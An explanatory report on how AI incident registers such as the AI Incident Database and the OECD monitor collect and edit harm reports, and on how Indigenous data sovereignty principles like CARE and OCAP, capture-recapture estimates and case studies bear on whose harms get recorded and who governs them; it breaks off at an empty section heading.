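# Indigenous Data Sovereignty and AI Harm Reports: Whose Harms Are Recorded and Who Governs the Record

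## How AI incident registers work and what Indigenous data sovereignty asks

An AI incident register is a collection of reports about harm involving artificial intelligence, with rules for what goes in, how editors describe it and who may read it. The best-known registers are public websites, which governments, companies and researchers consult to learn how AI systems have hurt people. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership, use and interpretation of data about themselves, their lands, languages and cultures. It is relevant to a register whenever the register publishes an entry about harm to an Indigenous person or community.

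Two features of AI incident registers make it difficult to apply Indigenous data sovereignty to them. First, most entries start from news coverage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database's editors rely mainly on public material such as media reports, legal allegations and company disclosures. The heading of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes it as an "automated media discourse monitor". Second, the people in an entry rarely decide anything about it. An editor or a language model, usually working from a journalist's account, decides whether the entry appears, how to label the harm and whom to count as harmed.

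### What counts as an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. In a near harm event, something outside the system stops an injury already on its way, as when a bank employee halts a transfer to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause.

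The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses a differently worded definition. In brief, the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines incidents as actual harms and hazards as potential dangers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* more fully defines an incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

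AIID has a similar category called "issue", but it counts near harms as incidents. Its Incident 8, for example, concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which looks more like a hazard under the OECD's wording.

Both definitions can cover harm to a people as well as to an individual. The OECD names communities, and AIID's field for the harmed party accepts groups and institutions. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data to train an AI system; the system itself must have helped cause the harm. This rule matters more for Indigenous peoples than for most, because the taking of data is one of their main complaints. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, introduces an opinion piece, written with Gio Lugo Miole, that calls for Indigenous authority over how AI systems use their data, languages, knowledge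 and cultural materials. If a company copied recordings of an endangered language to train a speech model, AIID's rule would exclude the copying until the model caused further harm, though the OECD's clause on rights might cover it.

### How an entry gets into the AI Incident Database

In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes its model as aviation, an industry that became safe by archiving and studying its accidents. According to the AIID, early compilers relied on Google, opening promising links from the first three pages of search results.

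Today an entry begins with a report, which anyone may submit. A report is a source document with its address, title, author, dates and full text. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, learned from correspondence with AIID that most contributors submit passively, sending in articles they have read about incidents. If an entry on the same event already exists, an editor adds the report to it. If not, the editor checks that the source describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, and a real or narrowly avoided harm, with enough evidence, and then writes the entry. The entry has a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the system, its developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use) and the harmed party.

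Incident 101 in AIID shows how much editors decide. It concerns Dutch families whom the authorities wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. As Paeth and colleagues point out, nobody outside can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, if it has. It is also unclear whether the scandal is one incident or a separate incident for each family. AIID's editors chose to cover all the families in one entry, which is defensible for a database that people need to search.

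The harmed party's own account ranks low among sources. For the report that anchors an entry, Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary public document such as a court filing, then independent reporting, then specialised or local sources. A first-hand social-media post comes fourth, and only where it is the sole direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. This ranking guards against fabrication, but it also leaves a person whom no court, regulator or reporter has noticed with few ways into the database. Before publication the editor works through twelve checks on matters such as scope, novelty, date, tone and clean web addresses, but none involves contacting the person or group harmed.

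The rules do offer some protection. Editors first record harmed people as a class and add a name only where it helps readers understand the event. An elderly man named in a local paper as a scam victim, for example, is recorded as "elderly scam victims". Editors can also revise an entry when later sources contradict it, and can attach a harmed party's own action, such as a lawsuit, as a response.

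Very few people make the final decision on an entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs AIID under a board with three voting members. According to the database's *About* page, two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, resolve submissions. Atherton is also the largest contributor, credited with 3,336 reports, equal to 57 percent of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted in mid-2026. The database then held 1,460 incidents, about twice the 750 or so that Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024.

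### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

AIM collects incidents from news coverage rather than from contributors. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The articles come from Event Registry, a news-intelligence platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. AIM takes the clusters that carry an AI-related tag.

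One entry, dated 10 November 2026, began with news that Bulgaria's ombudsman, Velislava Delcheva, opposed a bill under which an automated system would flag medical disability decisions for review. She warned that people could wrongly lose rights and payments. In the OECD's published method, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, first discards clusters of articles that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, uses a summary to classify each remaining cluster as an incident, a hazard or an unrelated event. The models then classify every article separately, and the cluster takes the most common label, so one first marked as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and descriptive fields from three articles in different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its country. Finally, software finds the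 ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini checks whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The Bulgarian case was classified as a hazard because nobody had yet lost a payment. The entry lists "General public" under "affected stakeholders", although the people at risk are those who hold disability decisions.

The software runs daily on events from one to four days old, and adds articles to an entry for four days after the event. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, and the summary dates from when the entry goes online. If a news story misdescribes a community, and the community's council meets two weeks later and issues a correction, press coverage of that correction will probably not reach the original entry.

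The published sequence includes no human editor, so the models determine the final content of an ordinary entry, using categories and instructions set by people at the OECD. The OECD does not verify the third-party information and tells readers not to report the contents as its official views. It is developing an open submission process and intends to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

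Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in mid-2026. By 12 November 2026 the OECD showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. (The methodology page gives two daily averages, about 10 new entries and about 30, and this growth fits the higher one.) Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in AIM than in AIID, and many more articles about general patterns that the models had mistaken for single events, so these totals do not make AIM ten times as complete as AIID. Policy work still uses the numbers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the same data into 14 themes and tracks how each rises and falls.

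The third register, AIAAIC, is named for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to a notice by Jeremy Singer-Vine on the website beSpacific. It began as a private project on reputational risk and grew into an independent public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of AI tools. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it covers controversies as well as incidents. The submission form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires an email address and a real name. AIAAIC promises to keep reports confidential, and its reviewers decide on each one using its own user guide. The repository is an online spreadsheet, and AIAAIC suggests that readers who want to filter it make their own copy, which won't reflect later corrections or removals. Singer-Vine's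 undated notice gave a count of more than 1,000 entries, which is now some years old.

### Where Indigenous data sovereignty came from

The movement began as a response to research by outsiders. Governments counted Indigenous peoples and universities studied their bodies, lands and customs, generally for purposes those peoples had not set. In a case often cited as a warning, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe in the early 1990s for work on diabetes, and scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration. Donors had signed consent forms, but the tribe had never agreed to the later studies. The tribe sued, and the university settled in 2010.

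Indigenous organisations in several countries turned such grievances into rules. First Nations in Canada drew up the OCAP principles in the late 1990s. The Māori network Te Mana Raraunga published its own principles in 2018, and Maiam nayri Wingara did the same in Australia. Sámi bodies in the Nordic countries and Indigenous groups in the United States and Asia have frameworks too. In September 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, whose members come from many of these places, issued a common set, the *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*.

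CARE draws its authority from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration affirms self-determination and requires free, prior and informed consent for certain decisions, meaning that a people agrees without pressure, before the act, and knowing the relevant facts. The Alliance interprets the Declaration's protection of heritage, knowledge, resources and territories as protection of Indigenous data, including data that governments and institutions have collected about Indigenous peoples. This is an interpretation, though a natural one. The Declaration is not a treaty, and CARE is guidance rather than law.

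Neither CARE nor the Alliance's later statement on it mentions incident registers, so applying them to registers is an inference, though a small one where an entry describes an Indigenous community. Applying them is harder because the same entry is also evidence about a company or a public agency. A register that needed the deployer's permission to publish would be useless, and CARE gives a claim to that control to the people whom the data describe, not to deployers. But a single paragraph can describe both the community and the deployer, so withholding what it reveals about the community may also hide what the company or agency did.

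The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* adds two clarifications relevant to registers. CARE is a minimum, and a people's own principles come first where they exist. CARE also applies to data already collected, which would include the thousands of register entries now online.

### CARE, OCAP and FAIR

CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and the original text divides each into three.

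Collective benefit means designing data systems so that Indigenous peoples gain from them. Institutions should support Indigenous nations in using and reusing data for their own development, and any value from the data should return to the communities fairly. Data should also improve services and give communities insight into outsiders' policies and programmes. A register suits this last aim well, since a nation could use a good record of automated decisions to see what an agency's software is doing to its members. AIID's list of its current users includes system architects, product developers, public relations managers and researchers, but it includes harmed communities only as part of the general public.

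Under the principle of authority to control, Indigenous peoples have rights in both their knowledge and their data, including a collective and individual right to free, prior and informed consent to collection and use. They also have a right to data that fit their worldviews and help them govern, and a right to write their own protocols and lead decisions about access. Because the principle covers obtaining data as well as withholding them, a nation that cannot get what a register holds about its members has a complaint even if the register has published nothing.

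The responsibility principle says that anyone working with Indigenous data must show openly how the work supports self-determination and collective benefit. The Alliance calls data use "unviable unless linked to relationships built on respect, reciprocity, trust" and mutual understanding, on terms the people concerned define. An editor who knows a community only from a news article has no such relationship with it. The Alliance also expects data users to help build skills and infrastructure in communities, and to provide resources for data grounded in Indigenous languages, worldviews and experience.

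Ethics means putting Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing first at every stage in the life of the data. Data should not stigmatise a people or portray it mainly in terms of its problems, and the people concerned should be the ones to assess benefit and harm. Processes should correct imbalances of power and include Indigenous representatives. Those in charge should consider future uses, and the descriptive fields should record where data came from, why they were collected, and what limits, including limits of consent, apply to reuse. AIID's submission form records where data came from in detail, including the date someone downloaded the article, but it has no field for consent.

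OCAP is older and more concrete than CARE. Ownership means that a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management that affects the nation. Access is the nation's right to obtain information about itself, wherever it is held, and to decide who else can obtain it. Possession is physical custody of the information, which lets the nation enforce the other three principles. CARE has no separate principle of possession, so a register that consults a First Nation carefully but keeps the only copy of the records on its own servers could satisfy much of CARE and still fall short of OCAP.

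Both differ from FAIR, a set of principles that scientists published in 2016 to help people and machines find and reuse research data. A restricted record can still qualify as FAIR if its description includes instructions for requesting it. The Alliance objects that such principles focus on features of data that make sharing easier while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". It presents CARE as a complement to FAIR.

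| Principles | What the letters stand for | Origin | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | Findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable | Research data management, 2016 | Whether others can find and reuse the data |
| OCAP | Ownership, control, access, possession | First Nations in Canada, late 1990s | Whether a First Nation governs and holds information about itself |
| CARE | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics | Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2019 | Whom the data describe, who decides and who gains |

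AIID already follows the FAIR principles well. Its entries have stable numbers and standard fields, and anyone can download the whole database. That openness lets outsiders check the editors' work, and a register should not give it up without good reason. Meeting the CARE principles as well takes more than good formatting.

| CARE principle | Question for a register |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | What does a community gain from an entry about harm to its members? |
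| Authority to control | Who can refuse publication? |
| Responsibility | To whom do the editors answer for the way they describe a community? |
| Ethics | Who judges what the harm was, and whether publishing it will cause more? |

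## Measuring whose harms are missing

A register has undercoverage when harms are missing from it for any reason. Underreporting is narrower and includes only harms that people know about but do not report. A family may suffer from a decision without learning that software contributed to it, and even the best reporting form would not bring that harm to an editor. An audit for undercoverage therefore has to trace every step from a harm to an entry and find where each community's harms are lost.

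### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable. Someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must exist and survive. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

To see how each filter can fail, suppose a child-welfare agency uses software to rank families for investigation. The software treats crowded housing as a sign of neglect, so the agency repeatedly sends investigators to a remote Indigenous community where housing is scarce.

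The pattern is hard to detect because each family sees only its own investigation. Someone could find it by comparing investigation rates across towns, but the agency holds those figures. In a community of 400 people, three extra investigations in a year also look like chance.

**Attribution.** The agency's letters do not mention a score. Families who have dealt with child-welfare agencies for generations can already explain the harm by ordinary prejudice, and they may be partly right. AIID treats a system as implicated if the harm would not have happened without it, which a family can rarely show where discrimination is older than the software.

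**Recording.** The agency may overwrite the score when it closes the case. The family may complain in its own language to a council member who does not write the complaint down.

**Disclosure.** The council may keep careful minutes that no journalist or AIID contributor sees, and some people have good reasons to keep quiet. The organisations that run AI systems often know the most about failures but seldom publish it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents from the three main registers with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. These incidents were all already public, so the share of all harms that companies report is probably lower.

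**Capture.** Suppose a local radio station covers the investigations in the community's language. AIM's news platform may not carry the station, and few AIID contributors are likely to hear it. Some contributors use keyword alerts or machine translation, but translation tools are weakest for languages with little written text online. A broadcast about "the new computer system" will not trigger an alert for "artificial intelligence".

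The AI Incident Database (AIID) admits specific events, so its editors may reject a report that describes four years of practice, even if the pattern is well documented. In a similar example from Mengesha and colleagues, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, and its owner replaces it before anyone has formally named the pattern. They consider such a harm unlikely to be included.

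Losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose two hypothetical communities each suffer 1,000 harms, which must pass six filters to be recorded. If each filter lets through 80 percent of the harms that reach it from the first community, 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, remain, leaving 262 entries. If the rate for the second community is 50 percent, 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, remain, leaving 16 entries. A reader of the register would conclude that the first community suffers about sixteen times as much harm, although both suffer equally.

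By the same arithmetic, fixing one filter would recover only some of the missing harms. If editors found every available report about the second community, its capture rate would rise from 50 to 100 percent, but its entries would rise only from 16 to 31. Better translation or a wider news search would help, but most of this community's harms never reach the news. Real pass rates will vary from filter to filter, and nobody has measured them for any register.

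An auditor can still gather evidence on each filter:

| Filter | Evidence an auditor could seek |
|---|---|
| Detection | Rates of decisions and errors by community, from the agency or company that holds them |
| Attribution | Whether decision letters and public inventories name the software |
| Recording | How long agencies keep scores, and what complaints community bodies have on file |
| Disclosure | Interviews or surveys asking people what happened and whom they told |
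| Capture | A sample of local and Indigenous-language media, checked against the register |
| Scope | A log of rejected submissions, with the reason for each rejection |

A register's staff could do the work in the last two rows on their own. The rest depends on agencies, companies and communities, and a community may decline the survey.

### Who supplies the reports

AIID depends on a small group of people to record harms. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932 and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. If the 3,336 reports credited to Daniel Atherton are all among the named submissions, the other 122 named contributors sent an average of about 13 each.

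AIID has acknowledged this effect on its contents for years. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, wrote that the data reflected "the geographic biases of incident submitters", who lived largely in the English-speaking world. The database accepted only English at the time, though contributors now submit some material from other languages. McGregor also described a bias in the companies reported. Much of the early data came from people working at partner organisations of the Partnership on AI, the non-profit coalition that then ran AIID, and this helped put Google, Facebook and Amazon among the most reported companies.

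Even a register that listed every harm to a community could contain no account from any of its members. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children (1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID). Every incident reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and no child's own account appeared. One case began when students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The record of what happened to the girls comes from other people.

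The same study included cultural dispossession, a harm that Indigenous critics of AI often raise, in its list of possible harms to society, but the researchers assigned that label to none of the 1,331 incidents. Some children may still have suffered cultural loss that the labels did not record. Each incident could carry only one label for harm to society, so a more dramatic harm would have displaced a less dramatic one. The news reports behind the incidents also favour sudden and shocking events over slow losses.

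### Counts by country, race and Indigenous status

The clearest regional figures are for Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, found that between February 2020 and July 2026 incidents from African countries averaged about 1.3 percent of those in AIM and 4.2 percent in AIID. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Most of the recorded African incidents were deepfakes, scams and similar harms, which happen in public and are easy to find. Although AIID's editors search African news and fact-checking sites, Iradukunda attributes the gap to the structure of the registers, which can record only what someone has already made public.

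These percentages do not show how many African harms are missing, because fewer harms may occur in regions where fewer AI systems are in use. Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that a raw count combines: how readily people report harms, how much a population is exposed to AI systems, and how often exposure leads to harm. A low count can come from any of the three. Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that AIID receives more reports when the public pays more attention to AI, while journalists may lose interest in incidents that have become routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger effect.

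Existing counts by race are too coarse to show how many of the people harmed were Māori, Sámi or Cree. *AI for All* (2024) examined 551 AIID incidents and judged that 189 involved diversity and inclusion, 78 of them directly linked to race. In AIAAIC, it linked 62 incidents to race and 36 to ethnicity.

A count by country would not reveal the gap for Indigenous peoples either. According to the OECD, AIM lets readers sort incidents by country and by type of affected stakeholder, so anyone could calculate New Zealand's share. But that figure would combine Māori with everyone else in the country, and the Sámi, whose homeland crosses Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, would be split among four national totals. There appears to be no published count of register entries by Indigenous status or by the language of the harmed party, so the size of the gap is unmeasured.

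Outside data can sometimes show how much a register is missing. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who had come to them for support. They found two matching incidents in AIID for 2024. Using OpenAI's published figures on its users and its models' replies, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations that year. Part of the difference arises because the two sources count different things, and AIID is not expected to list every bad reply. The estimate also assumes that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT. Even so, the register gave almost no indication of how common the problem was. The researchers could make the estimate because a company had published the numbers, but an auditor has no such data when an agency keeps its risk scores private.

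### Estimating the total from two lists

When no outside figure exists, the overlap between two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, for example, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the marked fish are in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

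The formula for lists of harms is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of harms on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a legal clinic lists 60 harms, a newspaper archive lists 40, and 12 harms are on both lists. The archive contains 12 of the clinic's 60 harms, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all harms, the total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. Together, the two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different harms, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

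This simple version assumes that the population stays the same while people compile the lists and that the analyst matches entries correctly. It also assumes that a harm's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other, and that all harms are about equally easy to list.

AI incident registers badly violate the last two assumptions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the incidents in AIM, AIID and AIAAIC all come from publicly available news. Suppose again that 200 harms occurred, but only 100 reached the press. Two registers independently list 60 and 40 of those 100. The second register lists 40 percent of the reported harms, so it should include about 40 percent of the first register's 60, or 24. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of harms that reached the press but only half the number that occurred.

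The other 100 harms had no chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap contains no information about them. A third register built from news would not help. MIT's incident tracker would not help either, because it applies a language model to AIID's own reports, and MIT warns of sampling bias in them. An auditor needs a list compiled in a different way, such as a legal clinic's case files or a record kept by the community itself.

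Errors in matching usually raise the estimate instead. If an analyst fails to recognise four of the 12 shared harms in the first example, m falls to 8 and the estimate rises from 200 to 300. Such failures are likely with AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents. They first joined records that shared an article address or an AIID number, then looked for other matches mainly among records dated within 45 days of each other. Yet where they knew both dates, the typical record was dated 117 days after the harm began, so two registers can easily date the same harm months apart. They also instructed the language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but a capture-recapture estimate based on the collection could be too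 high.

We should not expect the two errors to cancel out. News-based registers could give a useful estimate of the AI harms that reached the press, but they would provide very little information about a community that the press ignores.

### The dispute over Peru's dead

The best-known test of capture-recapture in a largely Indigenous population concerns war deaths rather than AI. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the 1980–2000 conflict between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. From the testimonies it received, the commission concluded that three-quarters of the dead had spoken Quechua or another Indigenous language as their mother tongue, compared with 16 percent of the population in the 1993 census.

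*Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) describes how the commission's analysts combined its own records with lists from the national ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations. A team of 18 people matched the names and found 21,951 different victims. The capture-recapture estimate, published in 2003, was 69,280 deaths, which meant that more than two-thirds of the dead were on none of the lists.

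The weak point was the estimate of who had done the killing, because the lists covered different victims. The commission's list contained 9,034 of the 9,336 recorded killings by Shining Path, while one human rights group attributed only 2.5 percent of its cases to the guerrillas. The lists overlapped too little for the analysts to estimate Shining Path's victims directly in most of the 59 regions they had defined. Instead, they estimated the combined victims of the guerrillas and the state, then subtracted a separate estimate of the state's victims. This gave 31,331 deaths caused by Shining Path and made the guerrillas the main killers, although the raw records attributed more killings to the state.

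Rendón (2019), in *Capturing Correctly*, rejected the subtraction and estimated the deaths caused by each perpetrator directly, allowing for records that named no perpetrator. The estimated total was about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for a larger share than Shining Path.

Two of the original analysts answered that direct estimates were possible in only nine of the 59 regions, where the lists overlapped enough. Lists tend to overlap more where few deaths are hidden, so using these nine regions to represent the country underestimates the number of hidden deaths. The analysts also added a new list, from a government census of victims published in 2006, which raised the number of people known to have been killed by Shining Path to 17,687. That was more than the 15,089 estimated in the version of Rendón's work they tested.

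In a rejoinder, Rendón gave the direct estimate as 18,341 and argued that the new count of 17,687 was much closer to it than to the commission's 31,331. That argument is weak because a count of known victims is a minimum, and the true total could be far higher. Rendón also raised a more serious objection, showing that the subtraction method systematically predicts negative numbers of killings, which are impossible.

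Manrique-Vallier and colleagues then re-estimated the deaths using all seven lists. Their statistical model sorts victims into unseen groups, each with its own chances of appearing on each list, so the estimates do not depend on every death being equally easy to document. Their cautious estimate was 58,234 deaths and their more liberal one 65,958. They again found that Shining Path had killed more people than the armed forces. All three researchers had worked on the original study, so they were checking their own work, but the new data and model address several of the original study's weaknesses.

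The commission was right that many deaths were missing from the lists. The seven lists together name 34,962 victims, about 13,000 more than the analysts had in 2003. The total death toll is less certain, with serious estimates ranging from 48,000 to 69,000. Estimates of the harms missing from an AI incident register will probably be even less precise, because the Peruvian lists at least came from different kinds of organisations.

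The dispute also shows that the method works worst for victims whom only one organisation has documented, because their records hardly overlap with anyone else's. If a community's harms appear only in its own files, m is zero and the formula cannot produce an estimate. Matching records also requires identifying details. The Peruvian researchers needed an agreement with the ombudsman's office to use the commission's confidential records. A register's auditor would need a community either to share such details or to do the matching itself.

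### Missing women in two federal databases

Comparing two totals without matching the cases is quicker, but the result is easy to misread. A much-quoted example, also from outside AI, appears in *Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women & Girls*, a 2018 report by the Urban Indian Health Institute, a tribal epidemiology centre in Seattle. According to the report, the National Crime Information Center, a database the FBI runs for police, had 5,712 reports of missing American Indian and Alaska Native women and girls in 2016. NamUs, the Justice Department's public database of missing persons, had logged 116 cases.

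The two numbers measure different things, so they do not show that 98 percent of the cases were missing from the second database. The first counts reports made during a year. It includes people who came home within days, and a girl who ran away three times could add three reports. NamUs mainly holds cases that remain unsolved, and in 2016 most police forces had no duty to use it. A fairer comparison would use only open cases. In 2018 the Associated Press counted 633 open cases of missing Native American women in the FBI's database. The NamUs figure is a little under a fifth of that. The years and age groups do not match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is still large.

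The institute's own search, reported in the same study, is a better model for auditing a register. Its researchers requested records from police in 71 cities, then looked for further cases in news archives, on social media and through families and community members. They identified 506 missing or murdered women and girls, which they considered an undercount. Police records lacked 153 of these cases. The 934 news articles the researchers examined covered only 129 of the 506, so a register compiled from those articles would have left out about three quarters of the cases.

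Some of the missing cases may have been in police files under the wrong race. Several police departments that searched their records for "Indian" victims sent the institute lists that included people with South Asian surnames.

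## Deciding which community has authority over a report

An editor who records race carefully can still make the mistake of treating "Indigenous" as only a race. A citizen of the Cherokee Nation belongs to a people with a government, courts and a board that reviews research. Editors who plan to publish an account of harm to Cherokee families can therefore consult the Nation first.

The argument that a people has a say over a report of harm has three premises: peoples have a right of self-determination, governing data about a people is part of that right, and a report of harm can be data about a people. If all three are true, how much of a say the people has depends on what "governing" and "about" mean.

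### From self-determination to data

Self-determination has a firm basis in treaty law. The two International Covenants of 1966, the UN's main human rights treaties, share a first article under which all peoples freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. In *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, Barume (2025) argues that Indigenous peoples are peoples in this sense and that their rights bind states whatever domestic law provides. eCampusOntario's *First Principles in Research Data Management*, a Canadian textbook chapter, more cautiously states that the UN Declaration becomes law only where a country legislates for it. The two positions are compatible if the right comes from the Covenants and the Declaration spells out what that right requires.

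Neither text binds a private register directly. The non-profit behind the AI Incident Database has not ratified either one, so a people's claim against it is usually moral rather than legal. Tribal law can reach some outsiders. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* describes how the Navajo Nation's research code requires researchers to accept Navajo civil jurisdiction over their work. But an editor in another state who summarises a newspaper article has probably never applied to the Navajo board or accepted that jurisdiction.

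The inference from a right to self-determination to a right over data is less secure. Its fullest official statement is the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data, including with regard to data collection* (2025), a study by a group of experts who advise the Human Rights Council. They find that thirteen articles of the Declaration imply, but do not state, a right to access and control data. In a draft resolution that October, the UN Human Rights Council (2025) took note of the study, which is weaker than endorsing it.

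There is also the practical argument that a people that runs clinics and schools cannot plan without figures on its own members, or contest government figures it has never seen. This is a good argument for access to data but a weaker one for control over what other people write. France has a right of self-determination too, yet it has no right to approve what a Belgian newspaper prints about French citizens. Supporters of such control would need to explain why the Navajo Nation should have more power over a register than France has over the newspaper.

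One answer is that France never lost control of its own information. It has a statistics office, a large press and diplomats to correct errors. Barume describes the Declaration as remedial, meaning that it restores rights other peoples already exercise and adds no special ones. A remedy for lost control would plausibly give a people authority over data outsiders took from them and a chance to be heard when outsiders describe them, but not obviously a veto over true statements about a company.

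The Declaration's wording supports the same division. *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Leonard, Russo and colleagues, 2023) relies especially on two of the Declaration's articles. Article 18 gives Indigenous peoples a right to participate in decisions that would affect their rights, while Article 31 gives them a right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. If a speech model reproduced a sacred song, an entry that quoted the song would come under Article 31. An entry about a welfare score that misjudged families would mostly come under Article 18, which guarantees participation in the decision but not control over it.

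### When a report is Indigenous data

The UN study gives a wide and a narrow definition of Indigenous data. The wide one includes data that are "about, from or may affect" Indigenous peoples. The narrow one includes only data that derive from them and concern their membership, knowledge systems, customs or territories.

The study gives the example of New Zealand, where supermarkets introduced facial recognition and Māori have been misidentified in some cases. A register entry on this would easily meet the wider definition, but it is doubtful under the narrower one because a camera's error in a shop has little to do with Māori customs or territory. An entry on India's digitisation of land records, which the study also discusses, would meet both definitions even if it named no individual. According to a submission the study cites, the programme dispossessed Adivasi communities because it did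 not account for collective ownership.

The wider definition would cover almost every entry about a national welfare system, since such systems affect Indigenous people along with everyone else. Requiring each Indigenous people's permission for all of these entries would be unreasonable. The UN Expert Mechanism distinguishes between data explicitly about Indigenous peoples, data that include them as one group among several, and data that affect them indirectly. It accepts that rights cannot apply uniformly to all data or all data holders.

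A report about a company's system is usually data about the company, the person harmed and their people. A register can avoid much of the difficulty of deciding who has authority over the report by dividing the entry.

| Part of the entry | Whom it is about | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The system, its developer and deployer, its known errors | The company or agency | The editor, on the evidence |
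| The harmed party's name, health and own account | The person | That person |
| The people's name, lands, language and customs, and counts of its members | The people | The community authority |
| Recordings, files or knowledge that the people supplied | The people, whatever else they show | The community authority |

Some sentences belong in two rows. "The score penalised homes where grandparents live with their grandchildren, as is usual in this nation" describes both a model and a custom. The editor can write instead that the score penalised large households, which keeps the fault in the record, and ask the nation about the rest. If the sentence can't be reworded this way, the nation should have a say in how the sentence describes the nation, but should not be able to delete the fault. Otherwise a company could escape scrutiny when its system misread something sacred or private.

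A workable test for a register is whether any part of a report came from a people, identifies the people or its lands, language or knowledge, or identifies individuals as its members. Those parts are Indigenous data, and the register needs the people's permission to use them. If a report has no such parts but publishing it could still affect a people, the register should consult that people but does not need its permission.

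An editor could evade this test by writing "local families" without saying who they were, but then the counts by Indigenous status that are missing now would stay missing. The UN experts want data that distinguish Indigenous people, provided that individuals identify themselves as Indigenous. An editor should therefore record how the harmed party identifies, but leave that field unpublished until the Indigenous community concerned has answered.

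### Migrants, disabled people and racial minorities

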